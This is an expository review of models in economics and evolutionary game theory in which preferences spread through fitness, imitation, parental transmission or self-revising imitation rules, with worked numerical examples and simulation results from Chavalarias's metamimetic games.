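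People respond to frequency to some extent. Srivastava and Schrater cite gambling experiments in which participants preferred options that won often to options that paid more on average. This is evidence for a rule that counts wins, but the agents on the Frozen Lake count every encounter, including each fall into the hole.

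## Population models in which preferences spread by success or upbringing

The preferences in a population can change even if each person's preferences stay the same for life. If thrifty people raise more children than spendthrifts, and children take after their parents, the population becomes thriftier. Population models track the share of each type of agent, where a type is usually defined by a preference or a utility function.

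A modeller also needs a rule for which types spread. In many models, the types with higher fitness spread, where fitness is a measure of success that the modeller fixes in advance, such as number of offspring or total material payoff. In other models, people imitate one another, or parents bring up their children to share their values.

### Acting on preferences, spreading by payoffs

Güth and Yaari introduced the "indirect evolutionary approach" in 1992. Agents in these models act on their preferences, and the material payoffs of their choices determine how fast their type spreads. Preferences that differ from fitness can survive when agents interact, because an agent can gain from how its neighbours respond to its preferences. If an agent lived alone, any such preference would sometimes lead to a worse choice, so only agents whose preferences matched fitness exactly would survive.

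Suppose a farmer's neighbour can let his cattle graze on her field, which raises his payoff by 2 and lowers hers by 3. She can then retaliate, which lowers her payoff by a further 1 and his by 4. A farmer who cares only about her own payoff won't retaliate, because she would end up with −4 instead of −3. The neighbour knows this and lets his cattle in.

Now suppose she enjoys revenge as much as 2 units of payoff. After a trespass, retaliating is worth −4 + 2 = −2 to her, which is better than −3, so she would retaliate. The neighbour foresees that trespassing would leave him with 2 − 4 = −2, so he keeps his cattle at home. The vengeful farmer's payoff is 0, and she never has to retaliate. If farmers with higher payoffs have more children, a taste for revenge will spread, even though acting on it would always lower the farmer's payoff.

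Güth (1995), in *An Evolutionary Approach to Explaining Cooperative Behavior by Reciprocal Incentives*, reports that mutants with an incentive to retaliate when harmed reproduce more successfully, even though they retaliate too late to prevent the damage.

### Optimists and realists

The farmer's taste for revenge costs her nothing because she never acts on it. Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *The dynamic evolution of preferences*, study preferences that agents act on all the time. In their main example, two people each choose how much effort x to put into something, and each receives

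payoff = (α − b × other's effort − own effort) × own effort

Here α is the basic return to effort, and b is between −1 and 1. When b is positive, each person's effort lowers the other's return. Realists know the true α, while optimists believe it is α + τ. An optimist makes the same choices as she would if she knew the true α but got an extra τ of enjoyment from each unit of effort, so the model covers tastes as well as false beliefs.

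When α = 19 and b = ½, two realists who each respond as well as they can to the other both choose an effort of 7.6 and earn 57.76. If an optimist with τ = 1 replaced one of them and the remaining realist kept her effort at 7.6, the optimist would choose 8.1 and earn 57.51, losing 0.25 by working too hard. But the realist does better by reducing her effort when the optimist works harder. The optimist settles at an effort of about 8.13 and the realist at about 7.47, and the optimist earns 58.02.

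| | Against a realist | Against an optimist |
|---|---|---|
| A realist earns | 57.76 | 55.75 |
| An optimist earns | 58.02 | 56.00 |

Optimists earn more than realists against either opponent, so they spread. Heifetz and colleagues distinguish the direct effect of a bias, which works through the agent's own actions, from its indirect effect on what others do. A small bias has a negligible direct effect because the agent is close to her best choice. With τ = 0.1, the direct loss in the example is 0.0025, but the optimist ends up nearly 0.05 ahead. Larger biases are less successful; an optimist with τ = 5 would earn only about 54 against a realist.

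Heifetz and colleagues prove that the population in this example ends up with a single bias:

τ = b²α / (4 + 2b − b²)

For α = 19 and b = ½, this is exactly 1. Realism wins only if b is 0, when neither person's effort affects the other.

Their general theorem treats types as if they were moves in a game whose payoffs are fitness. Suppose we eliminate every type that does worse than some other type against all possible opponents, then do the same with the types that remain, and so on. If only one type is left, the population converges to it from any starting mix that includes the full range of types. The theorem holds for any well-behaved process in which types that earn more grow faster, whether they have more children, attract more imitators or take part in more of the interactions. Much of the earlier work had shown only that a population already made up of one type could resist newcomers,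 which left open whether a population would ever reach that state.

Success in this competition need not make anyone better off. In the example, everyone earns 56 when all are optimists, but would earn 57.76 if all were realists. A lone realist among optimists would earn only 55.75, so the population stays optimistic. Whether optimism lowers everyone's earnings depends on how the two people affect each other. With b = −½, each person's effort raises the other's return, and with α = 11 the surviving bias is again 1. Optimists among themselves then earn 56, while realists would earn only about 54.

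### When nobody can see what others want

In both examples, the other person knows or discovers whom they are dealing with. Suppose instead that the neighbour cannot tell vengeful farmers from the rest and knows only that a share s of them are vengeful. He expects 2 − 4s from grazing, so he lets his cattle in whenever fewer than half of the farmers are vengeful. Vengeful farmers then retaliate and get −4, while the others get −3, so vengefulness cannot spread when it is rare. Neither can optimism if nobody can recognise it, because an optimist among realists who expect to meet other realists earns 57.51, while they earn 57.76.

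In *Evolution of Preferences* (2007), Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya prove general results about which outcomes are stable when preferences evolve in two-person games. If people can observe each other's preferences, a stable outcome must be efficient, meaning roughly that they could not all do better by switching to another common way of playing. If they cannot, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the game played for material payoffs, meaning that neither player can gain materially by changing only their own action.

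In the prisoner's dilemma that Ann and Bob played, people who like mutual cooperation can earn 3 each instead of 1 if they recognise each other, by cooperating among themselves and defecting against everyone else. If they can't recognise each other, defectors pass for cooperators and earn 4, and only mutual defection is stable.

The optimists seem to contradict the efficiency result, since everyone can see their optimism and they still earn less than realists would. The explanation is probably that Heifetz and colleagues let people differ only in how far they misjudge α. This excludes a newcomer who behaves like an optimist towards optimists but restrains herself with her own kind. If two such newcomers each chose an effort of about 6.3, they would both earn about 60, so their type would spread.

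How far this applies to people depends on how well they can judge each other's preferences. Heifetz and colleagues extend their method to cases where people can observe preferences in only some interactions, or can signal them at a cost. People who deal with each other repeatedly can infer a good deal from past behaviour. But strangers who meet once usually can't, so the indirect effect alone does not explain why someone would be generous to a stranger.

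### Tastes that protect against mistakes

Mohlin and Rigos (2024), in *Preferences as Heuristics*, give a reason why preferences could differ from fitness even if nobody observed them. In their model a person chooses between acting and not acting, and sometimes makes a mistake, though less often when more is at stake. She may also have a taste κ for acting, which is added to the true advantage:

perceived advantage of acting = true advantage + κ

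If her mistakes follow a standard formula, she acts with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−β × perceived advantage)), where a larger β means fewer mistakes. Mohlin and Rigos assume that people come to have the κ with the highest average material payoff.

A trader decides in each deal whether to be honest about her goods. In four deals out of five, her payoff is 1 higher if she is honest, because the customer would discover a lie. In the fifth, it is 1 higher if she lies. With β = 1, the taste for honesty that maximizes her average payoff is about 1.8.

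| | No taste for honesty | Taste of 1.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Lies when honesty would pay | 27% | 6% |
| Is honest when lying would pay | 27% | 69% |
| Average gain over always lying | 0.53 | 0.62 |

The taste for honesty makes one kind of mistake much more common, but that kind matters in only a fifth of the trader's deals. A trader who never made mistakes would gain 0.80 without the taste, and having it could only reduce her gain. Mohlin and Rigos prove this in general, so tastes spread in their model only because people are bad at working out which choices earn the most.

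A higher payoff from acting can make the best taste less favourable to acting. Suppose acting is better by 1 half the time and worse by 1 the other half. The best taste is then zero. If the advantage of acting when it is better rises from 1 to 3, the best taste becomes slightly negative, at about −0.26, because the person almost never misses an advantage of 3 but still often acts when she shouldn't. Mohlin and Rigos exclude such cases by assuming that the probability of acting does not change too quickly with the perceived advantage. Under that assumption, any improvement in the payoffs from acting makes the best taste more favourable to it.

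Mohlin and Rigos use the model to explain differences between societies. It implies that people dislike lying more where liars are more likely to be caught, and like cooperating more where they expect to meet the same partners again. If people carry their tastes over from one situation to another, a generous choice in an anonymous laboratory game could reflect a real preference that developed in dealings with people who would remember how they were treated. This would help explain generosity towards strangers.

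### Learning from rewards that evolve

A preference can also affect fitness by changing what an agent learns. Dridi and Akçay (2018), in *Learning to Cooperate*, model pairs of animals that play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly and learn by trial and error. Each animal inherits four numbers that determine how rewarding or unpleasant it finds each of the game's four outcomes. After each round, it adds the number for that outcome, multiplied by a learning rate, to the value of the action it took. It tends to choose the action with the higher value. The numbers stay fixed for life, and the animal's material payoffs determine how many offspring inherit them.

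Suppose both animals find mutual cooperation worth 1, being exploited worth −1, and the other two outcomes worth 0. Dridi and Akçay's equations then imply that each animal becomes more likely to cooperate if its partner cooperates more than half the time, and less likely otherwise. Two animals that begin by cooperating 60 per cent of the time will learn to cooperate, while two that begin at 40 per cent will learn to defect. An animal whose partner always defects also learns to defect. The learning rate falls over time, so the first few rounds strongly influence whether a pair learns to cooperate or defect.

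Dridi and Akçay find that conditional rewards, positive for mutual cooperation and negative for being exploited, tend to be evolutionarily stable. Selfish rewards that always lead to defection also succeed. Purely other-regarding rewards evolve only under special conditions. These results fit the observation that many people cooperate if others do, while some don't cooperate at all.

Cooperation in this model doesn't always need a special reward, however, because some of it comes from the learning rule. The animals add up their rewards instead of averaging them, so an action they take often can build up a high value even if the other action would give a larger reward each time. Suppose cooperating raises the partner's payoff by 3 and lowers the animal's own by 1, and two animals find each outcome exactly as rewarding as its material payoff. By the same equations, they will learn to cooperate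 if both already do so more than two thirds of the time.

### Why evolution would produce preferences at all

Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, use an analogy to a firm to explain why animals want food and company instead of simply wanting offspring, even though fitness decides which types spread. A manager knows more than the owner about daily business, so the owner leaves decisions to the manager and uses a contract to steer them. Similarly, an animal knows where the food is today, which no inherited programme could specify. But it cannot find out within one lifetime how a balanced diet affects its descendants. An inherited utility function can supply that information because it reflects what worked for many generations of ancestors.

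Robson and Robalino illustrate this with a choice between two options. Option A produces two offspring with probability ⅔ and one with probability ⅓, and option B has the reverse probabilities. One animal tries each option once and keeps the one that produced more offspring, choosing at random if they tie. It will end up with B a third of the time. An animal with an inborn preference for A always chooses the better option. It has 1.67 offspring on average after making its choice, compared with 1.56 for the animal that experiments.

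Preferences are endogenous in these models because the models explain which ones become common. But these models rank preferences by fitness, and nothing that happens in the population can change how fitness is measured. Which preference is fittest may depend on who else is in the population, as it does for the vengeful farmers. Even if farmers come to love revenge, though, a ruined harvest never counts as a success in the model.

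### Imitation without fitness

In *The Selection of Preferences Through Imitation*, Cubitt and Sugden (1998) remove fitness from the model. Each person in a large population repeatedly takes one of several gambles. From time to time, someone compares their latest result with a randomly chosen person's and may switch to that person's gamble. The probability of switching depends only on the two results. Cubitt and Sugden ask whether the population comes to behave as if it were satisfying some preference.

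Suppose there are three gambles, each with three equally likely payoffs. A pays 2, 4 or 9, B pays 1, 6 or 8, and C pays 3, 5 or 7. People switch to another person's gamble whenever that person's result is higher. If one person takes A and another takes B, A pays more in five of the nine possible combinations. B beats C just as often, and C beats A just as often.

In a population that knows only A and B, everyone therefore ends up choosing A. Everyone ends up choosing B if they know only B and C, and C if they know only C and A. These outcomes amount to an intransitive preference for A over B, B over C and C over A, but no individual has this preference, since each person only wants more money.

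Preferences can take this form in regret theory, in which people care about how their result compares with what another choice would have brought. Cubitt and Sugden find that imitation between two options always selects behaviour that fits a preference relation of this general kind, and they give conditions that imitation must meet for the relation to be transitive. For example, the relation is transitive if the net flow of people from one gamble to another depends on the difference between fixed values of the two results, because the population then moves towards the gamble with the highest average value. If those values were amounts of money, none of the three gambles would become more common, because each pays 5 on average.

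When there are three or more options, people tend in the long run to choose one that no other option beats. If there is no such option, imitation may never settle down. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and half the population takes A, 30 per cent B and 20 per cent C. A grows at first because it gains more people from B than it loses to C. C also grows, because it gains from the many people who take A. As C becomes more common, A starts to shrink, then B recovers at C's expense, and the cycle repeats.

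An individual with circular preferences need not cycle as the population does. In *Some implications of a more general form of regret theory*, Loomes and Sugden develop a version of the theory in which such a person chooses from the whole set of options and neither switches endlessly nor keeps losing money through a series of trades. But the people in the imitation model compare only two results at a time, so nothing stops the population from cycling.

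Nermuth and Alós-Ferrer (2003), in *A comment on "The selection of preferences through imitation"*, point out that the imitation process is mathematically identical to the replicator dynamics, a standard model of natural selection, for a certain zero-sum game. This let them apply results that had already been proved. The working-paper version, by Alós-Ferrer and Nermuth (2002), describes two cases. In one, the population circles around a mixture of options without getting closer to it or further away, as it does with A, B and C. Judged by the population's apparent preferences, that mixture is both the best and the worst available, so it is hard to see how anyone could be said to prefer it. In the other, the population moves away from some options and towards others, and one can tentatively call the result a preference.

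The comment also reintroduces utility by defining a gamble's utility as its average advantage over the gambles people are currently taking. The population then moves exactly as if people imitated better-performing gambles in proportion to the expected gain. With the shares at 50, 30 and 20 per cent, this utility ranks C first, A second and B last. The ranking is transitive, but it changes with the shares and becomes stable only if they do.

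Alós-Ferrer and Nermuth admit that Cubitt and Sugden did not have this kind of "as if" explanation in mind. The explanation also uses a weak sense of "preference", because the utility function describes how the population moves and need not match anything its members want. The tendency to switch after seeing a particular pair of results stays fixed in the model, but it can change in simulations where people can also copy each other's way of deciding whom to imitate.

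### Parents who judge by their own values

Parents often care about what their children value, not just how well they do, and Bisin and Verdier (2001) model this in *The Economics of Cultural Transmission and the Dynamics of Preferences*. Each parent has one child, who is born without settled preferences. The parent first tries to pass on their own preferences, for example by spending time with the child or choosing a neighbourhood and a school. If this fails, the child copies a role model picked at random from the population.

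The parents are altruistic, but they judge the child's future choices by their own utility function. Bisin and Verdier call this "imperfect empathy". A thrifty father knows that a spendthrift daughter would enjoy her spending, but he values her choices as if they were his own, so he wants her to be thrifty. A spendthrift father likewise wants a spendthrift child.

Let q be the share of thrifty people, and let d be the probability that a parent of a given type succeeds directly. Then

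dq/dt = q(1 − q) × (d of thrifty parents − d of spendthrift parents)

The shares of the two types change only if parents of one type succeed more often than the other in passing on their preferences, because children who copy a random role model reproduce the existing shares on average. Bisin and Verdier focus mainly on cases where parents make less effort when their type is common. For example, a thrifty father has less need to teach his children thrift in a thrifty town than in a town of spendthrifts, because they can learn it from the neighbours.

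In a simple version, each parent's success rate equals the share of people who are of the other type. Thrifty parents succeed with probability 1 − q and spendthrift parents with probability q, so

dq/dt = q(1 − q)(1 − 2q)

Suppose 20 per cent of people are thrifty. Thrifty parents pass on their preference with probability 0.8, and a fifth of their remaining children copy a thrifty role model, so 84 per cent of their children become thrifty. Spendthrift parents pass on theirs with probability 0.2, and a fifth of their remaining children copy someone thrifty, so 16 per cent of their children become thrifty. The thrifty share of the new generation is therefore 0.2 × 0.84 + 0.8 × 0.16 = 0.296, an increase of 0.096, as the equation gives for q = 0.2. The share moves towards one half from either side, so both types survive.

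Bisin and Verdier prove that both types survive whenever each type's success rate falls steadily as the type becomes more common and reaches zero when everyone shares it. The two types need not end up equally common. If spendthrift parents in the example were half as successful, two thirds of the population would end up thrifty.

The result depends on how parents respond to their surroundings. If thrifty parents always succeeded 60 per cent of the time and spendthrifts 40 per cent, thrift would take over. If parents became more successful as their type became more common, whichever type began with a majority would take over. Other kinds of social learning can also have more than one possible outcome. *Endogenous Preferences* (Bowles and Chen, 2025) includes conforming to the majority among the ways preferences spread, and discusses how such positive feedback can give a population more than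 one stationary state.

Parents' efforts can be wasteful. When the population in the example is half thrifty and half spendthrift, both types of parents work equally hard and their efforts cancel out. The mix would stay the same if they all did half as much. Bisin and Verdier find that parents generally invest too much in shaping their children's preferences.

A preference can survive in this model even if it lowers material payoffs. Suppose thrifty people have slightly fewer children, which subtracts 0.2 from the bracket (1 − 2q) in the equation. Thrift would die out in a model based on fitness alone. Here the thrifty share settles at 40 per cent, because thrifty parents try harder to pass on their preference as their numbers fall. Bisin and Verdier show more generally that both types can persist when fertility differs between them.

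Mohlin and Rigos point out that parents who cared only about their children's material success would not teach them to cooperate at a loss. Material payoff would then again determine which preferences spread. Bisin and Verdier's parents have no common standard, because thrifty and spendthrift parents rank the types in opposite ways. Unlike in the models based on fitness, the preferences that spread are also the ones parents use to judge what to pass on.

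The modeller still decides which preferences exist, how strongly parents care about passing them on and how well their efforts work. The thrifty father never wonders whether his daughter might be right about spending, and unlike agents in models of identity, neither can choose their own values. Bisin and Verdier refer to evolutionary explanations of why parents judge by their own values. If those explanations are right, fitness is again the fixed standard, but it selects how parents care about their children rather than each value they pass on.

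## Simulations of imitation that changes its own criterion

The thrifty father in Bisin and Verdier's model never questions the values he tries to pass on. But people also learn from friends, colleagues and rivals, and in doing so they may change their minds about who is worth learning from. A young lawyer might copy the best-paid partner in her firm, adopt his concern for reputation, and from then on copy the partners with the best reputations. Some modellers have built agents that choose whom to copy by a criterion they can also copy from one another.

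### Borrowed desires

The French critic René Girard argued in 1961 that people borrow their desires from others. He drew the idea from novels by Cervantes, Stendhal, Flaubert, Proust and Dostoevsky. Antunes, Nunes and Coelho explain in *The Geometry of Desire* (2014) that traditional models of desire involve only a person and the thing she wants. Girard adds a "mediator", whose desire she copies. Both then want the same thing, so the mediator easily becomes her rival, and the rivalry can keep her desire alive.

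Two people can create a desire that neither had at first. Suppose Clara sees Daniel looking at a vase before an auction, when in fact he is looking at the clock behind it. She thinks he wants the vase, so she bids for it. Her bid makes Daniel want it, and he bids too. Clara's false belief that Daniel wanted the vase has become true because she acted on it.

In Girard's account, Daniel wants the vase because Clara wants it. If he instead bids because he thinks she is an expert on vases, he has only learned something about the vase. Girard also thought that people with such imitated desires often want to be like the mediator, who seems to need nothing from anyone, more than they want to own the object. Novels can illustrate this pattern vividly, but they can't show how common it is.

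The young lawyer would fit Girard's account if she wanted a good reputation simply because the partner wanted one. Economists usually have a different kind of imitation in mind, in which she already wants money and copies how the partner works because she sees that he earns the most. Her criterion then doesn't come from him. Chavalarias (2005), in *Metamimetic Games*, proposes a case in between. She copies the partner because he is the most successful by her own criterion, but she may copy his criterion along with his habits. If she does, she may next copy someone she would have ignored before.

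### Rules for choosing whom to copy

In Chavalarias's framework, an agent can observe and copy only its neighbours. Under its imitation rule, the agent scores each neighbour with a valuation function ν, then copies one or more traits from those with the highest score. A payoff maximiser scores neighbours by their material payoff, while a conformist scores them by the size of the group they belong to and so copies whatever most of its neighbours do.

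The valuation function works much like a utility function, except that it ranks the situations of other agents, which the agent can compare with its own. Two agents with different valuation functions can look at the same neighbours and envy different ones.

Chavalarias treats the imitation rule as a trait like any other, so agents can copy it. He also lets an agent hold several rules at once, in a chain in which each rule controls the ones below it. Suppose a trader wants to be rich and notices that the richest people around her buy whatever most others buy. She could adopt the chain

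(buy, copy the majority, copy the richest)

The trader follows the crowd only because it pays. If it stops paying, her top rule will lead her to drop the rule below it. An agent's "cognitive bound" is the largest number of rules it can hold in its chain, and she needs a bound of at least two.

With a bound of one, the trader has no room for both rules. She either keeps her old rule and does without the new one, or she becomes

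(buy, copy the majority)

and no longer remembers why she started following the crowd. Chavalarias calls the second possibility a reflexive update. By her old rule, the richest person's traits were the ones to have, and one of those traits was a different rule. She therefore applied "copy the richest" to itself and gave it up. If following the crowd later makes her poor, she won't mind, because she no longer judges by wealth.

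If a higher rule selects each rule, something has to select the highest one. Modellers usually fix the highest rule in advance or leave it to natural selection, as in the models that judge imitation by a fixed measure of success. Chavalarias objects that people and firms change their rules within a lifetime, which is too fast for genetic evolution. A rule that can act on itself ends the regress, because the modeller doesn't need another rule above it.

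Chavalarias admits that people have no hard-wired limit that forces such abrupt changes. He defends the reflexive update as a simplified picture of how means become ends. An activity may take up so much of someone's time that she forgets its purpose, or she may come to enjoy it more than what it was for. This is a reasonable defence of the result, but the mechanism is different. The trader drops her old aim because she has nowhere to store it, while someone who comes to enjoy an activity may still remember her old aim.

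He also presents the framework as specific to humans, arguing that only humans clearly know that they follow rules and can think about changing them. The simulations don't test this, because their agents replace their rules without thinking about them.

### A game with two agents

The smallest example has two agents, A and B, that repeatedly play a prisoner's dilemma. Each has a behaviour, cooperate or defect, and one rule, which makes it either a payoff maximiser or a conformist. The agents earn the same if they behave the same way, and otherwise the defector earns more.

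After each round, both agents update at the same time. A maximiser that earned less than its neighbour copies the neighbour's rule, then uses that rule to choose its behaviour. A conformist does the same whenever its neighbour differs from it in behaviour or rule, because with only two agents the neighbour counts as the majority.

Suppose A is a cooperating maximiser and B is a defecting conformist.

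| Round | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | cooperates, maximiser | defects, conformist |
| 2 | defects, conformist | defects, maximiser |
| 3 | defects, maximiser | defects, maximiser |

After the first round, A sees that B earned more and copies B's conformism. As a conformist, A then copies B's defection. B sees that A is different and copies A's rule, becoming a maximiser. It keeps defecting because defection paid more. After the second round, both have earned the same, so B is content as a maximiser. A, now a conformist, sees that B is different, so it copies B's rule and becomes a maximiser again.

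A gives up its original rule and later copies it back from B, which had copied it from A. Someone who compared only A's first and last rules would conclude that its criterion had never changed.

Each agent has two possible behaviours and two possible rules, so the game has 4 × 4 = 16 states. Six of them belong to attractors, which are states or cycles that the pair never leaves once it has arrived. Working through the update rules from every starting state gives:

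| Where the pair ends up | Starting states that lead there |
|---|---|
| Both defect and are maximisers | 9 |
| Both cooperate and are maximisers | 3 |
| Both cooperate and are conformists | 1 |
| Both defect and are conformists | 1 |
| Both are conformists and keep swapping behaviours | 2 |

The last attractor is a cycle of two states. If one conformist cooperates and the other defects, each copies the other at the same moment, so they swap actions each round and still differ.

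The other four attractors are single states. Chavalarias calls such a state counterfactually stable, which means that no agent, judging by its own rule, would be better off in a neighbour's place:

νᵢ(j) ≤ νᵢ(i), for every agent i and every neighbour j whose strategy differs from i's

Here νᵢ is agent i's own valuation function, and a strategy consists of a behaviour and a rule. The condition holds trivially in the two-agent game, because the agents reach stability only when they are identical and neither has anyone different to envy.

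Larger groups can be stable without being uniform. The journal version of the paper, *Metamimetic Games* (Chavalarias, 2006), describes a population in which everyone is everyone else's neighbour. Suppose 60 of its 100 members are conformists who cooperate and 40 are maximisers who defect. If mutual cooperation pays 3 to each, mutual defection pays 1 to each, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 while the cooperator gets nothing, each conformist earns 177 in a round and each maximiser earns 339. Neither type wants to change, because the maximisers already earn the most and the conformists already belong to the majority.

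Counterfactual stability does not depend on whether the agents could all do better in some other arrangement. Two defecting maximisers would both earn more if they cooperated, but they are stable because each compares itself only with the other.

### Small mistakes

So far the agents copy without error. Chavalarias then lets them occasionally pick a rule or a behaviour at random. These errors let the pair leave any attractor, but if they are rare, the pair spends nearly all its time in one state, in which both agents are maximisers and defect.

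If two maximisers are cooperating and one defects by mistake, the defector earns more, so the other copies it and both keep defecting. If two conformists are defecting and one becomes a maximiser by mistake, the other adopts the new rule because it differs from its own. A single change of rule also ends the cycle in which conformists keep swapping behaviours. Two cooperating conformists become defecting maximisers only after two separate mistakes, for example one that turns them into maximisers and a later one that leads them to defect.

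Two defecting maximisers, by contrast, recover from any mistake that only one of them makes. If one cooperates, it earns less and goes back to defecting. If one becomes a conformist, it finds that its neighbour is different and copies the neighbour's rule. The pair leaves this state only if both agents make a mistake in the same round, which almost never happens when mistakes are rare.

The surviving state therefore lasts because its rules repair single mistakes, not because it is best by some measure independent of the agents. Chavalarias notes that in larger games, the surviving states usually depend on whether agents make more mistakes about rules or about behaviour.

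### Ten thousand agents on a grid

*Endogenous distributions in multi-agents models* (Chavalarias, 2007) applies the framework to Nowak and May's 1992 simulation. In the original, agents on a grid play the prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours and copy whoever earned the most, and cooperation survives only when the temptation to defect is weak.

Chavalarias places 10,000 agents on a grid whose opposite edges join up, so that everyone has eight neighbours. Each agent plays one round with each neighbour and must either cooperate with all of them or defect against all of them. Two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each, and when only one agent defects, it gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. With these payoffs, cooperation would die out under Nowak and May's rule.

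The agents can hold only one rule at a time. There are four rules:

- payoff maximisers copy the neighbour with the highest payoff;
- payoff minimisers copy the neighbour with the lowest payoff;
- conformists copy the most common behaviour or rule around them;
- anti-conformists copy the least common one.

In each period, every agent plays its eight games and adds up its payoffs. It then uses its own valuation function to check whether any neighbours are better placed. If some are, and all of those have a different rule from its own, it copies the rule of one of the best-placed neighbours, chosen at random. Next, it uses its rule, which may be new, to decide whether to change its behaviour. If it still isn't among the best placed, it copies the behaviour of a neighbour that is. All agents do this at the same time, and they remember only the last period.

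With these two steps, an agent can copy a defector's rule and still cooperate. Suppose a payoff maximiser and five of its eight neighbours cooperate, so the maximiser earns 5 × 3 = 15. Another neighbour, with four cooperators around it, defects and earns 4 × 5 + 4 × 1 = 24, the highest payoff in the neighbourhood. If that neighbour and any others that earned more than 15 are all conformists, the maximiser becomes a conformist too. Most of its neighbours cooperate, so under its new rule it goes on cooperating.

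The agent changed its criterion because its neighbour earned a payoff of 24, but it behaves as it did before. The neighbour did well by defecting among cooperators, and conformism may have had little to do with its success. Chavalarias sets aside the question of how an agent works out which trait made someone successful. In this simulation, agents in effect attribute success to the rule first.

### Who is left at the end

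Chavalarias ran the simulation 50 times. Each run started with a quarter of the agents following each rule and 30 per cent of the agents cooperating. The population settled quickly, and the runs ended in much the same way.

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Conformists | 25% | about 48% |
| Payoff maximisers | 25% | about 27% |
| Payoff minimisers | 25% | about 20% |
| Anti-conformists | 25% | about 5% |
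| Agents that cooperate | 30% | 44% |

Conformists end up in large blocks where they are the majority, and anti-conformists are scattered over the whole grid. Maximisers and minimisers are mixed together. A minimiser always cooperates, because cooperating earns less than defecting whatever the neighbours do. A maximiser that defects against a minimiser gets 5 and leaves it with 0, so both do well by their own criteria.

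Cooperation rises, but nearly half of it at the end comes from minimisers, who make up about 20 per cent of the population and all cooperate in order to be poor. The simulation shows that cooperation can survive among agents with different aims, but few people would call it a model of people becoming more generous.

### Why the population settles while its members keep changing

Most agents change both their rule and their behaviour, some several times. The rule an agent starts with has little influence on the one it ends up with. Even so, the share of agents using each of the four rules soon stops changing.

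An agent stops searching when no neighbour is doing better by the agent's current rule. Changing the rule also changes what satisfies the agent, so an agent can become content without earning more, as the maximiser that became a conformist did. Agents that have settled no longer disturb their neighbours, which makes it easier for the neighbours to settle too. In the end only a few agents, mostly on the borders between blocks, keep switching.

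The final shares reflect how many agents can be satisfied under each rule at once. Any number of neighbouring conformists can be satisfied together, but anti-conformists can't all adopt the same trait and be satisfied, because the trait is then no longer rare. Maximisers compete, since each is satisfied only if no neighbour earns more. They do well next to minimisers, who want the low payoffs that maximisers are trying to avoid.

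Chavalarias makes two conjectures about the payoff-based rules. He expects more agents to follow such a rule when one behaviour does better than the other by that rule in most arrangements of neighbours. He expects fewer to follow it when the results of the same behaviour vary widely with who lives nearby, because an agent can then choose the right behaviour and still envy a neighbour who chose the same behaviour in a better location.

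In Cubitt and Sugden's imitation model, everyone wanted more money and the population could cycle for ever. Here the agents want different things, which helps them settle. Neither different aims nor shared ones guarantee this, though, and the two conformists keep swapping behaviours even though they share an aim.

### Other payoffs and starting conditions

Chavalarias varies the temptation to defect with a single number p between 0 and ½. Two cooperators get 1 − p each, and two defectors get p each. When only one defects, it gets 1 and the cooperator gets 0. A higher p makes the dilemma stronger because it shrinks the advantage of mutual cooperation over mutual defection.

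He tried values of p from 0.1 to 0.4 and starting levels of cooperation from 5 to 95 per cent. The final level of cooperation never fell below 9.5 per cent, and in most cases it was above 40 per cent. This final level depended heavily on how many agents cooperated at the start when the dilemma was weak, but hardly at all once p was above about 0.2.

Conformists were always the largest group, but their share fell as the dilemma became stronger, while the shares of maximisers and minimisers rose. This probably explains why, surprisingly, when few agents cooperated at the start, more cooperated at the end in a strong dilemma than in a weak one. In a weak dilemma, conformists tend to preserve the behaviour that was common at the start, which here is defection. A stronger dilemma leaves fewer conformists and more minimisers, who always cooperate.

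Cooperation in Nowak and May's simulation depended on all agents updating at the same moment. Chavalarias therefore ran a version in which each agent updated its rule and its behaviour only with certain probabilities. When agents copied others' rules, they also copied these probabilities, with small errors. When the probabilities started at one half, the populations formed patterns similar to the earlier ones.

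In *Endogenization of Time and Spatial Traits in Metamimetic Games*, a master's report supervised by Chavalarias, Batta (2012) reproduced the main results in a separate program. Batta then gave the agents limited lifespans, based on American census data, and replaced those that died with newcomers with random rules and behaviours. The starting level of cooperation no longer affected the outcome, and about half of the agents cooperated. The shares of maximisers and minimisers still grew with the strength of the dilemma.

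Batta found that when agents could copy how often others updated, they came to revise their rules less often than their behaviour. This would be sensible for an agent that wanted to give a rule a fair trial, but the agents were not programmed to be patient. He also let agents move to empty squares. Conformists gathered in compact blocks, and dissatisfied maximisers and minimisers moved around them.

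*Endogenization of Network Topology in Metamimetic Games* (Martins Ratamero, 2012), another report from the same group, replaced the grid with networks, usually of only 100 agents. With fixed links, cooperation depended on the starting conditions in much the same way on a grid as on a "small-world" network, which, like real social networks, has tight clusters and a few long-range connections.

Martins Ratamero also brought fitness back into the model by making survival depend on payoffs, which favoured maximisers. But when the selection pressure was very strong, so many agents died that all four rules drifted back towards a quarter each, because the program gave every newborn agent a random rule. He describes the work as very preliminary, and some of his results changed when he ran the program for longer or with more agents.

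### Satisfaction by one's own standard

Batta also measured how satisfied the agents were. An agent's satisfaction is its position between the worst-placed and the best-placed neighbour, judged by its own valuation function:

satisfaction = (own value − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value)

If all the values are nearly equal, satisfaction is set to 1. Average satisfaction measures how close the population is to counterfactual stability, where everyone's satisfaction is 1.

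Maximisers and minimisers were the least satisfied types, and average satisfaction fell as the dilemma became stronger. Batta compares this with psychological studies in which materialistic people are less satisfied. The resemblance is suggestive at best, because part of the result follows from how satisfaction is defined. An agent that ranks everyone by payoff will often have someone ranked above it, whereas all the conformists in a block can score 1.

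The measure also makes a change of criterion look like an improvement. If the cooperating maximiser that earned 15 had neighbours that earned between 9 and 24, its satisfaction is (15 − 9) / (24 − 9) = 0.4. If it then becomes a conformist and still cooperates, like most of its neighbours, its satisfaction with its behaviour rises to 1. Its payoff hasn't changed, so its satisfaction by its old criterion would still be 0.4.

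### How much of the change is endogenous

Chavalarias wants to derive the mix of aims in a population instead of assuming it. He quotes Hayek's remark that no participant or scientist knows all the ends that a market order serves. His simulations produce a mix that he didn't put in. No single score decides which rules spread, and an agent that becomes poorer may be doing better by its own rule.

The replicator dynamics, the standard model of natural selection described earlier, is a special case of Chavalarias's framework in which everyone has the same fixed rule and copies others with a probability proportional to their fitness. When agents have different rules, what counts as success depends on which agent is judging, and the process doesn't in general reduce to the replicator dynamics.

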